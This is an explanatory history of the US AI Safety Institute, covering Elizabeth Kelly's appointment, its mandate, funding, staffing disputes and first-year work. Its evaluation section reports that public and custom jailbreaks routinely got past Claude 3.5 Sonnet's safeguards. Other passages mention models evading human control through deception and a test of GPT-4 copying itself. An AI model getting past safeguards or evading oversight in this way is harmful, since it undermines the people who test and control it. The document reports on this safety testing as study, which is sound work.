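# The Appointment of Elizabeth Kelly to Lead the US AI Safety Institute

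## How the institute was created and what it was told to do

The US AI Safety Institute tested advanced AI models and wrote guidance on their risks. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. On 7 February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser in President Biden's White House, as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi, a NIST scientist, as its chief technology officer. The institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026. When Kelly was appointed, the institute had a list of tasks with deadlines, but Congress had not yet appropriated any money for it.

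### A laboratory, not a regulator

According to NIST, Congress founded it in 1901 because American industry had a poorer system of measurement than its British and German rivals. Its measurements and standards now underlie atomic clocks, computer chips, electronic health records and other technologies. NIST cannot fine a company or order a product off the market. NIST's *General Information*, an older page about the agency, describes it as non-regulatory, and *NIST*, an introduction from the engineers' professional body IEEE, notes that it does not enforce standards on industry. NIST works out how to measure something and publishes the method. Companies use the method if they find it helpful or if someone else, such as a customer or another agency, insists on it.

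AI was already part of this work. A provision that Congress added to the U.S. Code in January 2021 requires NIST to advance AI standards and develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It also allows NIST to support research on the safety and robustness of AI systems and, under a 2022 amendment, to set up testbeds that examine how these systems fail or are compromised by attacks. NIST published the framework, called the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023. Tabassi had led its development.

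By autumn 2023, NIST had a legal mandate to study AI safety and a well-known document to build on. NIST's *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110* (2024) attributes the assignment to the agency's "proven track record" in AI and in guidance on technological risk. That is true, but the lack of a ready alternative probably mattered as much, since a new regulator would have needed an act of Congress.

### The order and its deadlines

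Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It fills 36 pages in the Federal Register (*Executive Order 14110*, 2023), and most of it concerns other departments. When Biden wanted work from NIST, he generally instructed the Secretary of Commerce, "acting through the Director" of NIST, to complete it within a set number of days.

| Task for Commerce or NIST | Time allowed | Latest date |
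|---|---|---|
| Start work with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which a buyer could misuse to make a pathogen | 180 days | 27 April 2024 |
| Report on ways to authenticate, label and detect AI-generated content | 240 days | 26 June 2024 |
| Develop tools to help federal agencies manage the risks of their own AI | 90 days after guidance from the White House budget office, itself due on day 150 | 26 June 2024 |
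| Write companions for generative AI to the AI Risk Management Framework and to NIST's guide to secure software; launch an initiative on evaluating dangerous capabilities; write guidelines for red-teaming; help provide test environments | 270 days | 26 July 2024 |
| Plan for promoting AI standards abroad | 270 days | 26 July 2024 |
| Write guidelines for judging differential privacy, a mathematical method of limiting what shared data reveal about individuals | 365 days | 29 October 2024 |
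| Develop guidance on content authentication and detection | 180 days after the report on the same subject | 23 December 2024 |
| Report to the president on priority actions under the standards plan | 180 days after the plan | 22 January 2025 |

The third, seventh and eighth dates assume that officials took all the time allowed for the previous step. The most work was due on day 270, which was 26 July 2024, counting 31 October 2023 as day one and including the leap day. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) gives the same date. The last date in the table came two days after President Trump revoked the order.

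Two definitions in the order shaped the work. Red-teaming is a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, usually by people who attack it as an adversary would. A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Biden's examples of such risks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

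Biden asked NIST for guidelines that would let developers red-team their own models, and for benchmarks and test environments. He did not tell NIST to test any company's model. That role, for which the institute became known, came from the announcement two days later.

The order did impose some duties on AI companies, but through the Commerce Secretary rather than NIST. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a law on securing supplies for national defence, and gave the Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of dual-use foundation models. Until the Secretary set other thresholds, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that determine its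 outputs), and how the model had performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. What companies had to disclose would therefore have depended partly on NIST's voluntary guidelines. But a developer with alarming results only had to report them. This part of the order did not require anyone to submit a model for government testing or give any official the power to stop a release.

The institute received only part of NIST's share of the work. NIST said in autumn 2024 that its AI Innovation Lab had coordinated most of the guidance, its materials laboratory had handled the DNA screening, and the institute had written the draft guidelines on preventing misuse of dual-use foundation models.

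### An institute with no founding document

Official announcements differed on whether the institute already existed. On 1 November 2023, while in London for Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit, Vice President Kamala Harris told an audience at the US Embassy that she and Biden "have established" it, according to the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A White House fact sheet from the same day, *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), says the administration "is establishing" it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) says the department "will establish" it through NIST. Three months later, the opening paragraph of the department's release on Kelly and Tabassi, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key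 Executive Leadership*, used both "will be established" and "was established".

Biden's executive order did not require NIST to set up the institute, though some journalists have reported that it did, as in Government Technology's *National AI Safety Institute Consortium Takes Shape*. The order never mentions the institute by name, even though it set up a White House AI Council and told the Department of Homeland Security to form an AI Safety and Security Board. *The US Commerce Department is Creating an AI Safety Agency*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell, gets the sequence right, reporting that Biden directed Commerce to establish the institute two days after he issued the order.

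Commerce appears to have built the institute administratively over several months from November 2023, using powers that it and NIST already had. In its review of the executive order's first year, the department wrote that it had "established, staffed and stood up" the institute, which suggests a process rather than a single founding date. Revoking the order would not by itself abolish the institute, because the institute did not rest on it. The institute also had no law of its own, so a later Commerce Secretary could rename or redirect it without asking Congress.

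Officials in London announced a broader mandate than the tasks set out in the order. The institute would evaluate models and red-team them for dangerous capabilities. It would also write technical guidance for regulators considering new rules or enforcement, on subjects from watermarking to algorithmic discrimination. Harris argued in her speech that AI safety should cover harms such as a patient losing a health plan because of a faulty algorithm, as well as AI-designed bioweapons. Commerce emphasized the most advanced models. A new unit could not easily do all of this at once, so its leaders would have to choose which work to prioritize.

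The consortium's legal basis was much clearer. NIST invited companies, universities and other organisations to join a research group on AI measurement in a Federal Register notice of 2 November 2023, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023). It cited three existing statutes as authority, including NIST's own AI provision of 2021. Members had to contribute expertise, data, models or facilities and sign a cooperative research agreement, and NIST would accept applicants in the order their complete applications arrived. The notice listed nine areas of work, including benchmarks for harmful capabilities, red-teaming methods and tools for authenticating digital content. NIST later said the consortium's work began in January 2024. Raimondo launched it publicly on 8 February, the day after she named the institute's leaders.

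The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* records that more than 200 organisations had joined by then. Shepardson (2024), in *US says leading AI companies join safety consortium to address risks*, listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia among them, alongside banks such as JPMorgan Chase. The consortium continued after the institute was renamed. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium and added promoting AI adoption to its aims.

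### Powers and money

The institute could not compel developers to do anything, so it would need a developer's consent to test a model before its release. NIST's AI provision gives the agency authority to research, convene, publish and sign contracts, and all the standards it describes are voluntary. The officials in charge presented this voluntary approach as the plan. In remarks at the institute's first workshop, on 17 November 2023, the speaker described an approach that combined "ambitious voluntary measures" with standards and evaluation (NIST, 2023).

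The institute's funding took longer. On 5 January 2024, four senators, two from each party, asked the Senate Appropriations Committee for an initial $10 million, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young Leads Effort to Ensure U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation* (2024). Congress agreed in March, a month after Kelly's appointment. The senators who had requested the money described it as $10 million, but the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* gives the amount as "up to $10 million", which makes the figure a ceiling. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer called the funding a down payment.

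Congress had authorised $85.18 million for all of NIST's AI work in fiscal 2024, more than eight times the institute's $10 million, though an authorisation only sets what Congress may later spend. NIST as a whole had a budget of just over $1.6 billion, and MeriTalk's *Commerce, NIST Seeing Haircuts in FY2024 Spending Bill* reported that the bill that funded the institute also cut NIST's funding. Kowatek's *As NIST funding challenges persist, Schumer announces $10 million*, a copy of a VentureBeat article, relays a Washington Post investigation that had already found a leaking roof, black mould and frequent power cuts at NIST's offices. For the following year, a House committee's report to Congress proposed cutting NIST's overall budget by a further $45 million while increasing the part that pays for research.

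### The argument over housing it at NIST

Supporters of the choice could point to the reception of the AI Risk Management Framework. When NIST published it, Andrew Burt, a co-founder of the company BNH.ai and a former chief legal counsel, told AIwire (2023) that part of its advantage was being "voluntary, not regulatory", and predicted that it would set the standard anyway. Later evidence partly supports his prediction. Bhavin Shah, chief executive of the AI company Moveworks, told a House hearing that his firm followed many of NIST's recommendations, News From The States reported. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes state laws that point AI developers to NIST's framework, which can give a voluntary document legal weight without NIST enforcing it.

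This was also practical, because the companies held the models and much of the knowledge of how to test them. "We can't do it alone, the private sector must step up", Raimondo said at the British summit, as reported in Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*. Developers have less to fear from showing an unreleased model to a laboratory than to an agency that might punish them for what it finds. The consortium's long membership list is weaker evidence of trust than it looks, though, because joining gave a company a say in guidance it might later have to follow and did not commit it to any testing of its own models.

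Harris made one of the better arguments for the opposing view in the speech announcing the institute. She said that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing and public safety. She called the companies' voluntary commitments a first step and asked for legislation. If she was right, an institute that depended on developers' goodwill would be least effective with the developers who most needed oversight.

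Complaints about NIST's funding continued. Robusto (2025), in *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the agency "chronically underfunded" and urged Congress to grant the additional $47.7 million it wanted for its AI work.

A new president might also undo everything. Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) included the hopeful view that repeal would be much harder once agencies had finished most of the order's tasks. That applies to published guidelines, which companies can keep using after a repeal, but much less to an office that needs staff, money and a Secretary who wants it. In January 2025, Trump told his advisers to immediately review all actions taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

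Of these objections, only the one about money is specific to NIST. Any office that a Secretary set up without Congress would have lacked the power to compel testing, and the next Secretary could have closed it just as easily. Changing that required a statute. Senators introduced a bill, the U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), whose first operative section was devoted to the institute. The bill, which never became law, placed the institute under the heading of voluntary standards, so it would have made the institute harder to abolish without giving it power over developers.

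## How its leaders were chosen and how the choice was received

The institute had no statute and no power to compel anyone, so it depended heavily on the people who ran it. Raimondo filled its two top posts together. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, Kelly, as director, would manage the institute and coordinate its work with other AI projects in the department, at NIST and across the government. Tabassi, as chief technology officer, would lead the technical programs, which covered research, guidance and evaluations of AI models. Kelly said the institute's "first priority" would be the tasks that Biden's order had given NIST, and that she also wanted to build a long-term asset for the country. Raimondo did not say in her announcement how she had chosen the two or whom else she had considered.

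### Two careers

Kelly came directly from the National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates the president's economic policy, where she worked on financial regulation and technology. The department said she had led work on the domestic parts of the executive order (competition, privacy, and support for workers and consumers) and helped lead talks with allies on AI governance. An administration official told TIME that she had been involved in the order from the beginning.

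Her earlier career combined politics and finance. NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024) lists posts in the Obama White House and on Biden's transition team. She also ran operations at United Income, a financial technology start-up, and became a senior vice president at Capital One Investing, which bought United Income. She has a law degree from Yale, a master's in comparative social policy from Oxford and a bachelor's degree from Duke.

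Tabassi, an electrical engineer, had been at NIST since 1999. She started as a bench scientist and became known for her work in biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by fingerprints, faces or irises. SecureIDNews' *Women in biometrics 2016* (2016) traces her best-known work to 2002, when US homeland security officials were launching US-VISIT, a program for identifying foreign visitors, and wanted to know whether the fingerprints they collected were any good. The textbook method measured how sharp an image was, but Tabassi saw that a sharp image could still hold too little information to be useful.

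Tabassi judged a fingerprint by how well a computer could match it. Matching software gives each pair of prints a similarity score. The better the image, the further a second print from the same finger scores above prints from other people's fingers. Tabassi's algorithm, NIST Fingerprint Image Quality, predicts this gap from features such as ridge clarity, so an operator can reject a bad print while the person is still there. NIST released it as open-source software in 2004, and it became the de facto standard. She also edited four international biometrics standards.

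This resembled AI testing, where evaluators also have to show that a test score predicts something that matters in use, since a score can look precise without doing so. Tabassi moved into AI well before the institute existed. According to Brookings' *Elham Tabassi*, she led the creation of NIST's AI Innovation Lab in 2018 and later led work on the AI Risk Management Framework.

### A policy official above a scientist

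Kelly made the case for her background in a July 2024 interview, CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). She described the job as a combination of her two earlier ones, since it meant building a nimble start-up inside a government. Much of the work fit that description. The director had to recruit quickly on very little money, borrow experts on weapons and cyberattacks from other departments, persuade companies to hand over unreleased models, and negotiate with foreign governments. None of that is research, and a former White House aide would find most of it easier than a laboratory scientist would. Tabassi knew NIST from the inside and had the respect of people who worked on AI standards.

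Kelly had no technical research background, which is the obvious objection to her appointment. TIME's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024) called her "a lawyer by training". Her experience with the executive order was also less relevant than the announcement implied, because the institute would not carry out most of the parts she had led. Competition policy and support for workers have little to do with testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon. If a developer disputed a test result, Kelly would have to rely on others to judge who was right. She seems to have accepted this. When her CSIS interviewer asked why the institute did its own research, she pointed to the researchers she was recruiting and to NIST's scientists.

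Tabassi could fill only part of the gap, because her record was in measurement, biometrics and risk management, and she had not worked at a company that built frontier models. Her British counterpart, Jade Leung, left OpenAI in October 2023 to become chief technology officer of the UK's AI Safety Institute (Perrigo, 2024, *Jade Leung*). Hiring from a leading developer brings in recent knowledge of how such companies work, but the official may then have to judge former colleagues, a problem Tabassi did not have.

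Kelly's tie to one president was a separate weakness. In September 2024 TIME asked her how a Trump presidency would affect the institute. She answered that AI safety was "a fundamentally bipartisan issue" and cited the pending bill to authorise the institute. She also said senators from both parties had told her that its $10 million should have been $100 million. This was evidence of support for the institute, but not that a Republican administration would want a Biden aide to run it. Kelly left in February 2025, about two weeks after Trump took office (Insurance Journal, 2025). A career scientist might have lasted longer. But party ties cannot explain all the later turnover, since a director who served under Trump resigned in July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

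Many of the order's deadlines fell in July 2024, which was a good reason to choose a director who already knew the order and the officials behind it. Raimondo still needed someone who had tested frontier models, and she did not name that person until April.

### Praise from colleagues, little from anyone else

The department's announcement quoted five senior Biden administration officials praising the appointments. Lael Brainard headed the council where Kelly worked, and Bruce Reed was the president's deputy chief of staff. Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser and a former NIST director, said that Kelly understood how AI "affects people and business". Laurie Locascio, who then ran NIST, expressed confidence in both Kelly and Tabassi. Judging by their comments, the administration valued Kelly for her policy work and her ability to build coalitions, and none of the five claimed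 that she had technical expertise.

Most of the press reported the announcement without comment. SecurityWeek's *Biden Administration Names a Director of the New AI Safety Institute*, which carries the text of an Associated Press report, added information from Kelly's LinkedIn page to the official statement. FedScoop's *Raimondo announces picks for U.S. AI Safety Institute’s director, CTO* kept to the announcement. The Hill's *Top White House aide to lead AI Safety Institute* wrongly reported that Kelly had helped to draft "legislation" founding the institute, when there was no such law. Kelly described the institute's origin more accurately at a Washington AI Network (2024) event in August, calling it "very much a creature of" Biden's order, though not named in it.

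The most substantial outside comment came from Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and had earlier led Twitter's work on machine learning ethics. She told VentureBeat, for its article *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*, that she did not know Kelly personally. She did know Tabassi, whom she called "one of the most level-headed people I know", and she thought a scientist was right for the technical post. She also liked the choice of NIST, whose staff are career employees and not political appointees, and took it as a sign that the administration put science ahead of politics. That description fit Tabassi better than Kelly, who came from the president's own staff. Chowdhury's main complaint was about funding, and she called the institute "an unfunded mandate".

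Industry groups commented more on the institute than on its director. In a statement about his group joining the consortium, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called the institute a significant step forward. NAMIC, an insurance trade association, reported the appointment in a notice, *Kelly named as director of AI Safety Institute* (2024), without taking a position.

Members of Congress also focused on the institute. The senators who had requested its first $10 million praised the funding in Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Two Democrats and two Republicans sponsored the bill to authorise the institute, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill*. In December 2023, however, before Raimondo had named anyone to lead it,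 House Science Committee members from both parties wrote to NIST to criticise its lack of transparency over planned research grants connected with the institute. In the letter, quoted by VentureBeat, they described findings in the AI safety field as "often self-referential" and short of outside criticism. They were particularly worried about a planned partnership with the RAND Corporation, a think tank with links to the effective altruism movement.

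There was little independent comment on Kelly herself. The praise came from people who had worked with her in government, and there was hardly any public criticism, perhaps only because few people in AI research knew who she was.

### Five more appointments in April

Raimondo added five people to the leadership on 16 April 2024. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes their duties and backgrounds.

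| Name | Post | Main duty | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Design and run tests of frontier models for abilities that threaten national security | Computer scientist; led a team at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Shape the institute's strategy and explain it to outsiders | Anthropologist; ran research programs at the defence and intelligence research agencies DARPA and IARPA |
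| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Run operations and coordinate staff | Lawyer; managed internal operations for 300 staff at another Commerce agency |
| Rob Reich | Senior advisor | Bring in the views of civil society groups | Political scientist and philosopher, on leave from Stanford |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | Work with other countries' institutes and standards bodies | White House AI official; earlier worked at NIST on the AI Risk Management Framework |

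Christiano had experience that the February appointees lacked. At OpenAI he had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. He had also started one of the first projects in which outsiders tested companies' most advanced models, and that work later moved to the nonprofit METR.

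Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024), which first reported the announcement, included some praise from outside the administration. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, called Christiano exactly the calibre of expert the institute needed. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, saw the hiring as a sign that Commerce would treat AI risks in a "sensible, neutral, and balanced way". Axios added that staff alone would not be enough, because NIST was short of money and was asking Congress for $65 million to carry out the order.

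### The dispute over Christiano

Concerns about the institute's neutrality had already surfaced in March. On the day Schumer announced its funding, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees had threatened to resign if Christiano got the job. They reportedly feared for the institute's objectivity because of his association with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and with longtermism, the view that the long-term future of humanity should take priority. One source also complained that the department had rushed the hiring and kept it quiet.

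VentureBeat attributed its report to "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation". It did not name them, identify them as NIST employees or say how many people had threatened to leave. Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano had not answered the reporter's requests for comment by the time of publication. Ashley Belanger covered the story for Ars Technica after the April announcement. She wrote that the Commerce Department does not comment on its staffing and that she could not immediately reach Christiano. She found no NIST employee who had spoken publicly of stepping down. "Revolt" was a strong word for what two anonymous people had described, though some discontent at NIST is quite believable, given how different Christiano's field was from the agency's usual work.

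Neither Raimondo nor Kelly replied directly in public in this coverage. Raimondo went ahead with the appointment, and Locascio welcomed all five newcomers in the official announcement. Accounts differ on who picked Christiano. VentureBeat had heard that Raimondo chose him directly. Kelly told the Washington AI Network audience that she had hired her technical team herself and that it included the inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Both accounts can be true if Kelly recruited him and Raimondo approved the hire.

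Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, the only named expert in the March report, called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the tasks in Biden's order that concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But he also understood why NIST's scientists would be apprehensive, since the agency was used to "methodical measurement research" and was now setting up tests for hypothetical risks. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider if leading scientists did quit.

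After the appointment, critics focused on Christiano's forecasts. SiliconANGLE (2024) noted that people had called him a former "AI doomer" and repeated his remark on a podcast about a "50/50 chance" of doom. According to the fuller account in the NewsBlur copy, he said on the podcast that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover in which humans die, and up to a 50 percent chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. In a later blog post he gave a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, which included outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future. He described these numbers as guesses that often changed, and advised readers not to defer to them. Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, accused him of making them up.

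Forecasts like these would matter most if they affected how Christiano interpreted test results, and there is a little evidence that they did not. In 2023 his Alignment Research Center helped test whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could copy itself and operate without human help, and found it "ineffective" at doing so. Christiano also disagreed that AI development had to stop at once. He thought companies could defensibly continue if they had a good enough plan for detecting and responding to growing risks. His time at OpenAI was arguably a more practical concern, since the institute hoped to test that company's models.

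Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, raised a harder objection, about what the institute would choose to test. She told Ars Technica that talk of AI acting on its own distracts from what people do with the technology, and that NIST could have taken a different direction. A careful scientist can report every result honestly and still spend the institute's small budget on the wrong risks. But as Bender recognised, the underlying decision was Biden's. His order had already told NIST to work on dangerous capabilities, including the evasion of human control, and anyone in Christiano's post would have inherited those instructions.

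## How the leaders carried out their tasks in the first year

With Christiano and the other April recruits in place, Kelly had just over three months before the largest group of deadlines in Biden's order. NIST met those deadlines, but the institute wrote only one of the products released on 26 July 2024, a draft. The institute's best-known work that year was testing unreleased models and organising its counterparts abroad, neither of which the order had assigned.

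### Guidance on time, mostly from elsewhere in NIST

NIST released five products on day 270 and described them in *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*. It tracked its other tasks on a web page, *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Most of the guidance came from the AI Innovation Lab, which remained separate from the institute.

| Task | Deadline | What NIST delivered | Who did the work |
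|---|---|---|---|
| Start work with industry on screening DNA and RNA orders | 27 April 2024 | Agreement with a nonprofit research consortium, 16 February 2024 | Rest of NIST |
| Report on authenticating and detecting AI-generated content | 26 June 2024 | Public draft in late April 2024; report to the White House by October 2024 | Rest of NIST |
| Companions on generative AI and secure software; plan for AI standards abroad | 26 July 2024 | Three final documents, 26 July 2024 | Rest of NIST |
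| Initiative on evaluating dangerous capabilities | 26 July 2024 | Two evaluation programs, launched 29 April and 28 May 2024 | Rest of NIST |
| Test environments | 26 July 2024 | Dioptra, free software that measures how attacks degrade a model, 26 July 2024 | Rest of NIST |
| Guidelines for red-teaming | 26 July 2024 | Draft guidelines on misuse, 26 July 2024; second draft, 15 January 2025 | Institute |
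| Guidelines on differential privacy | 29 October 2024 | Draft, 11 December 2023; no final version by January 2025 | Rest of NIST |
| Guidance on content authentication and detection | 23 December 2024 | Final version of the April draft, 20 November 2024 | Innovation Lab and institute |

Five days after the July releases, Kelly told CSIS that no agency had missed any of the order's deadlines. For NIST's July tasks, that was true only if a draft counted. Biden had told NIST to "establish" red-teaming guidelines, and NIST counted the institute's draft towards both that task and the one on evaluating dangerous capabilities. Kelly promised a final version before the end of 2024. Instead, the institute published a second draft five days before Trump took office and left it open for comment until 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation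 Models*. Kelly left before the comment period ended, when the one document that was clearly her institute's own was still a draft.

The draft set out seven objectives and 21 practices for developers who want to stop people from using their models to build biological weapons, mount cyberattacks or produce sexual images of children. More than 70 experts commented on it. In response, the institute added appendices on testing methods and on the biological, chemical and cyber risks, and adapted the advice for developers who let anyone download their models. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do. Kelly hoped that customers would enforce the guidance. She agreed with her CSIS interviewer that a bank's technology chief, for example, could ask a supplier to show that it followed the practices.

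In October 2024, Biden expanded the institute's role by signing a national security memorandum that made it the center of the government's testing of advanced AI, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). By then the institute had agreements with two developers.

### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

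Rob Reich, one of the April recruits, recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that the main hope was for the institute to design and run tests the companies had already volunteered for in their commitments to the White House. Kelly said in July that all the leading developers had promised to work with the institute. On 29 August it announced its first written agreements, separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic.

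Each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also jointly research ways to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Early access let a developer fix a problem before the public could exploit it, while access after release gave testers more time and a chance to see how people used the model.

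The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The institute therefore could not make either company hand over a particular model, allow more time for testing, act on the findings or delay a release. It had even less power over developers that had not signed a memorandum. Two months later, Commerce still listed agreements with only two companies.

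Developers of the largest models sent the reports required by Biden's order to another part of Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security. In September 2024 the department proposed making them quarterly. Kelly told CSIS that the government kept the reports confidential. She also said that the institute cared more about new capabilities than model size, and named Anthropic's Sonnet as a smaller model that had improved. The institute could therefore get access to models below the reporting threshold if their developers agreed.

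### Testing the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the company released the model on 22 October 2024. They published results on 19 November in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and in a technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Far more capable models have since been released, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

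The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Testers asked Sonnet multiple-choice questions, gave it hints to see where it got stuck, and tried to trick it into answering harmful requests. For many tasks they ran it as an agent. A test program sent the model the task description, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed an action, which the program carried out on an isolated system. This repeated until the model solved the task or ran out of steps.

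The comparison models were the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, though not every test included all three. In the hacking tests, a model passed a challenge if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts.

| Test | Tester | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| 29 hacking challenges for technical people without security training | UK | 90% | 82% |
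| 14 hacking challenges for people with one to three years in security | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Nine tasks in improving a machine learning model (100% is the best human result) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

Several of these gaps are too small to mean much. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 US hacking challenges, and the best comparison model solved 14. By the testers' method, the standard error for 13 successes in 40 is about 7 percentage points, roughly three times the gap between the two models. On the harder British set, Sonnet led by five tasks to four. The US testers also found no statistically significant improvement over the earlier Sonnet on the machine learning tasks.

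The hints showed more clearly where the model failed. In one difficult British challenge, Sonnet consistently found two of three weaknesses but could not exploit the cryptographic one, even with help. In an easier challenge, the testers gave it the attack strategy and part of the code, but it still could not write a working attack.

For biology, the US testers used 1,166 questions from LAB-Bench, a public set of practical research problems. Sonnet did much worse than human experts on laboratory protocols, gene cloning and scientific figures, and about as well on reading tables. It slightly outperformed them on DNA and protein sequences, but only when it could use sequence analysis software. Testing the model without such tools would have understated what a user could do with it. The UK institute did not publish its biology results.

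The US testers tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and most of them worked. The British testers added their own jailbreaks and found that users could routinely get past the protections. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said the biology and safeguard results raised "alarming questions" about AI safety. Both institutes pointed out that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems, and that developers can have further protections against misuse. Anthropic confirmed the joint test in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. It had the initial findings when it released the model, but NIST's summary does not indicate that it changed anything in response.

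US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to treat the results as evidence that the model was safe or fit for release. They had tested a narrow set of abilities for a short time and expected users to find better ways to use the model and to break its safeguards. They had also tuned their agents mainly for the two Sonnet models. This made them less likely to miss a dangerous jump in ability, but it made Sonnet's lead over OpenAI's models less reliable.

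A month later the two institutes published a test of OpenAI's o1, again done before release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 45 percent of the US hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35 percent, and that the additional successes were all in cryptography. The institutes did not report on safeguards this time. The upgraded Sonnet, which had scored 57 percent on the machine learning tasks in November, was now one of the comparison models, yet the best comparison score on those tasks was only 49 percent. The institute may have changed its setup or left Sonnet out of that test, and in either case readers could not safely compare scores between reports.

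### The San Francisco meeting

Kelly wanted governments to agree on how to test AI, partly so that companies would not face a different method in every country. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to build a network of AI safety institutes. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) urged the members to settle their objectives, deliverables and timelines before they met.

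The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), the members named four priorities: research, common testing practices, shared ways of interpreting test results, and help for countries with less capacity. They repeatedly qualified these plans with "as appropriate". They also agreed that risk assessments should be reproducible, transparent and useful for decisions, among other things. They were clearer about objectives than timelines, and left the details of how to run the network for discussion at the meeting.

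Governments and foundations also promised more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. The total appears to count only one year of South Korea's four-year commitment. The $3.8 million American share came from the foreign aid agency USAID and also covered other AI work in the countries the agency helped.

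Before the meeting, American, British and Singaporean testers had tried out joint testing on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They met weekly and ran three public benchmarks, covering mathematics, answers based on a given text, and knowledge in fourteen languages. Some of the benchmarks were probably already too easy to tell good models apart, but NIST said the aim was to learn how to test jointly, not to produce new results. The testers learned that small differences in method could change the scores. This was useful to a network that wanted its members to trust each other's tests, and it is consistent with the unexplained difference between the institute's own November and December results.

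### Kelly on an unsettled science

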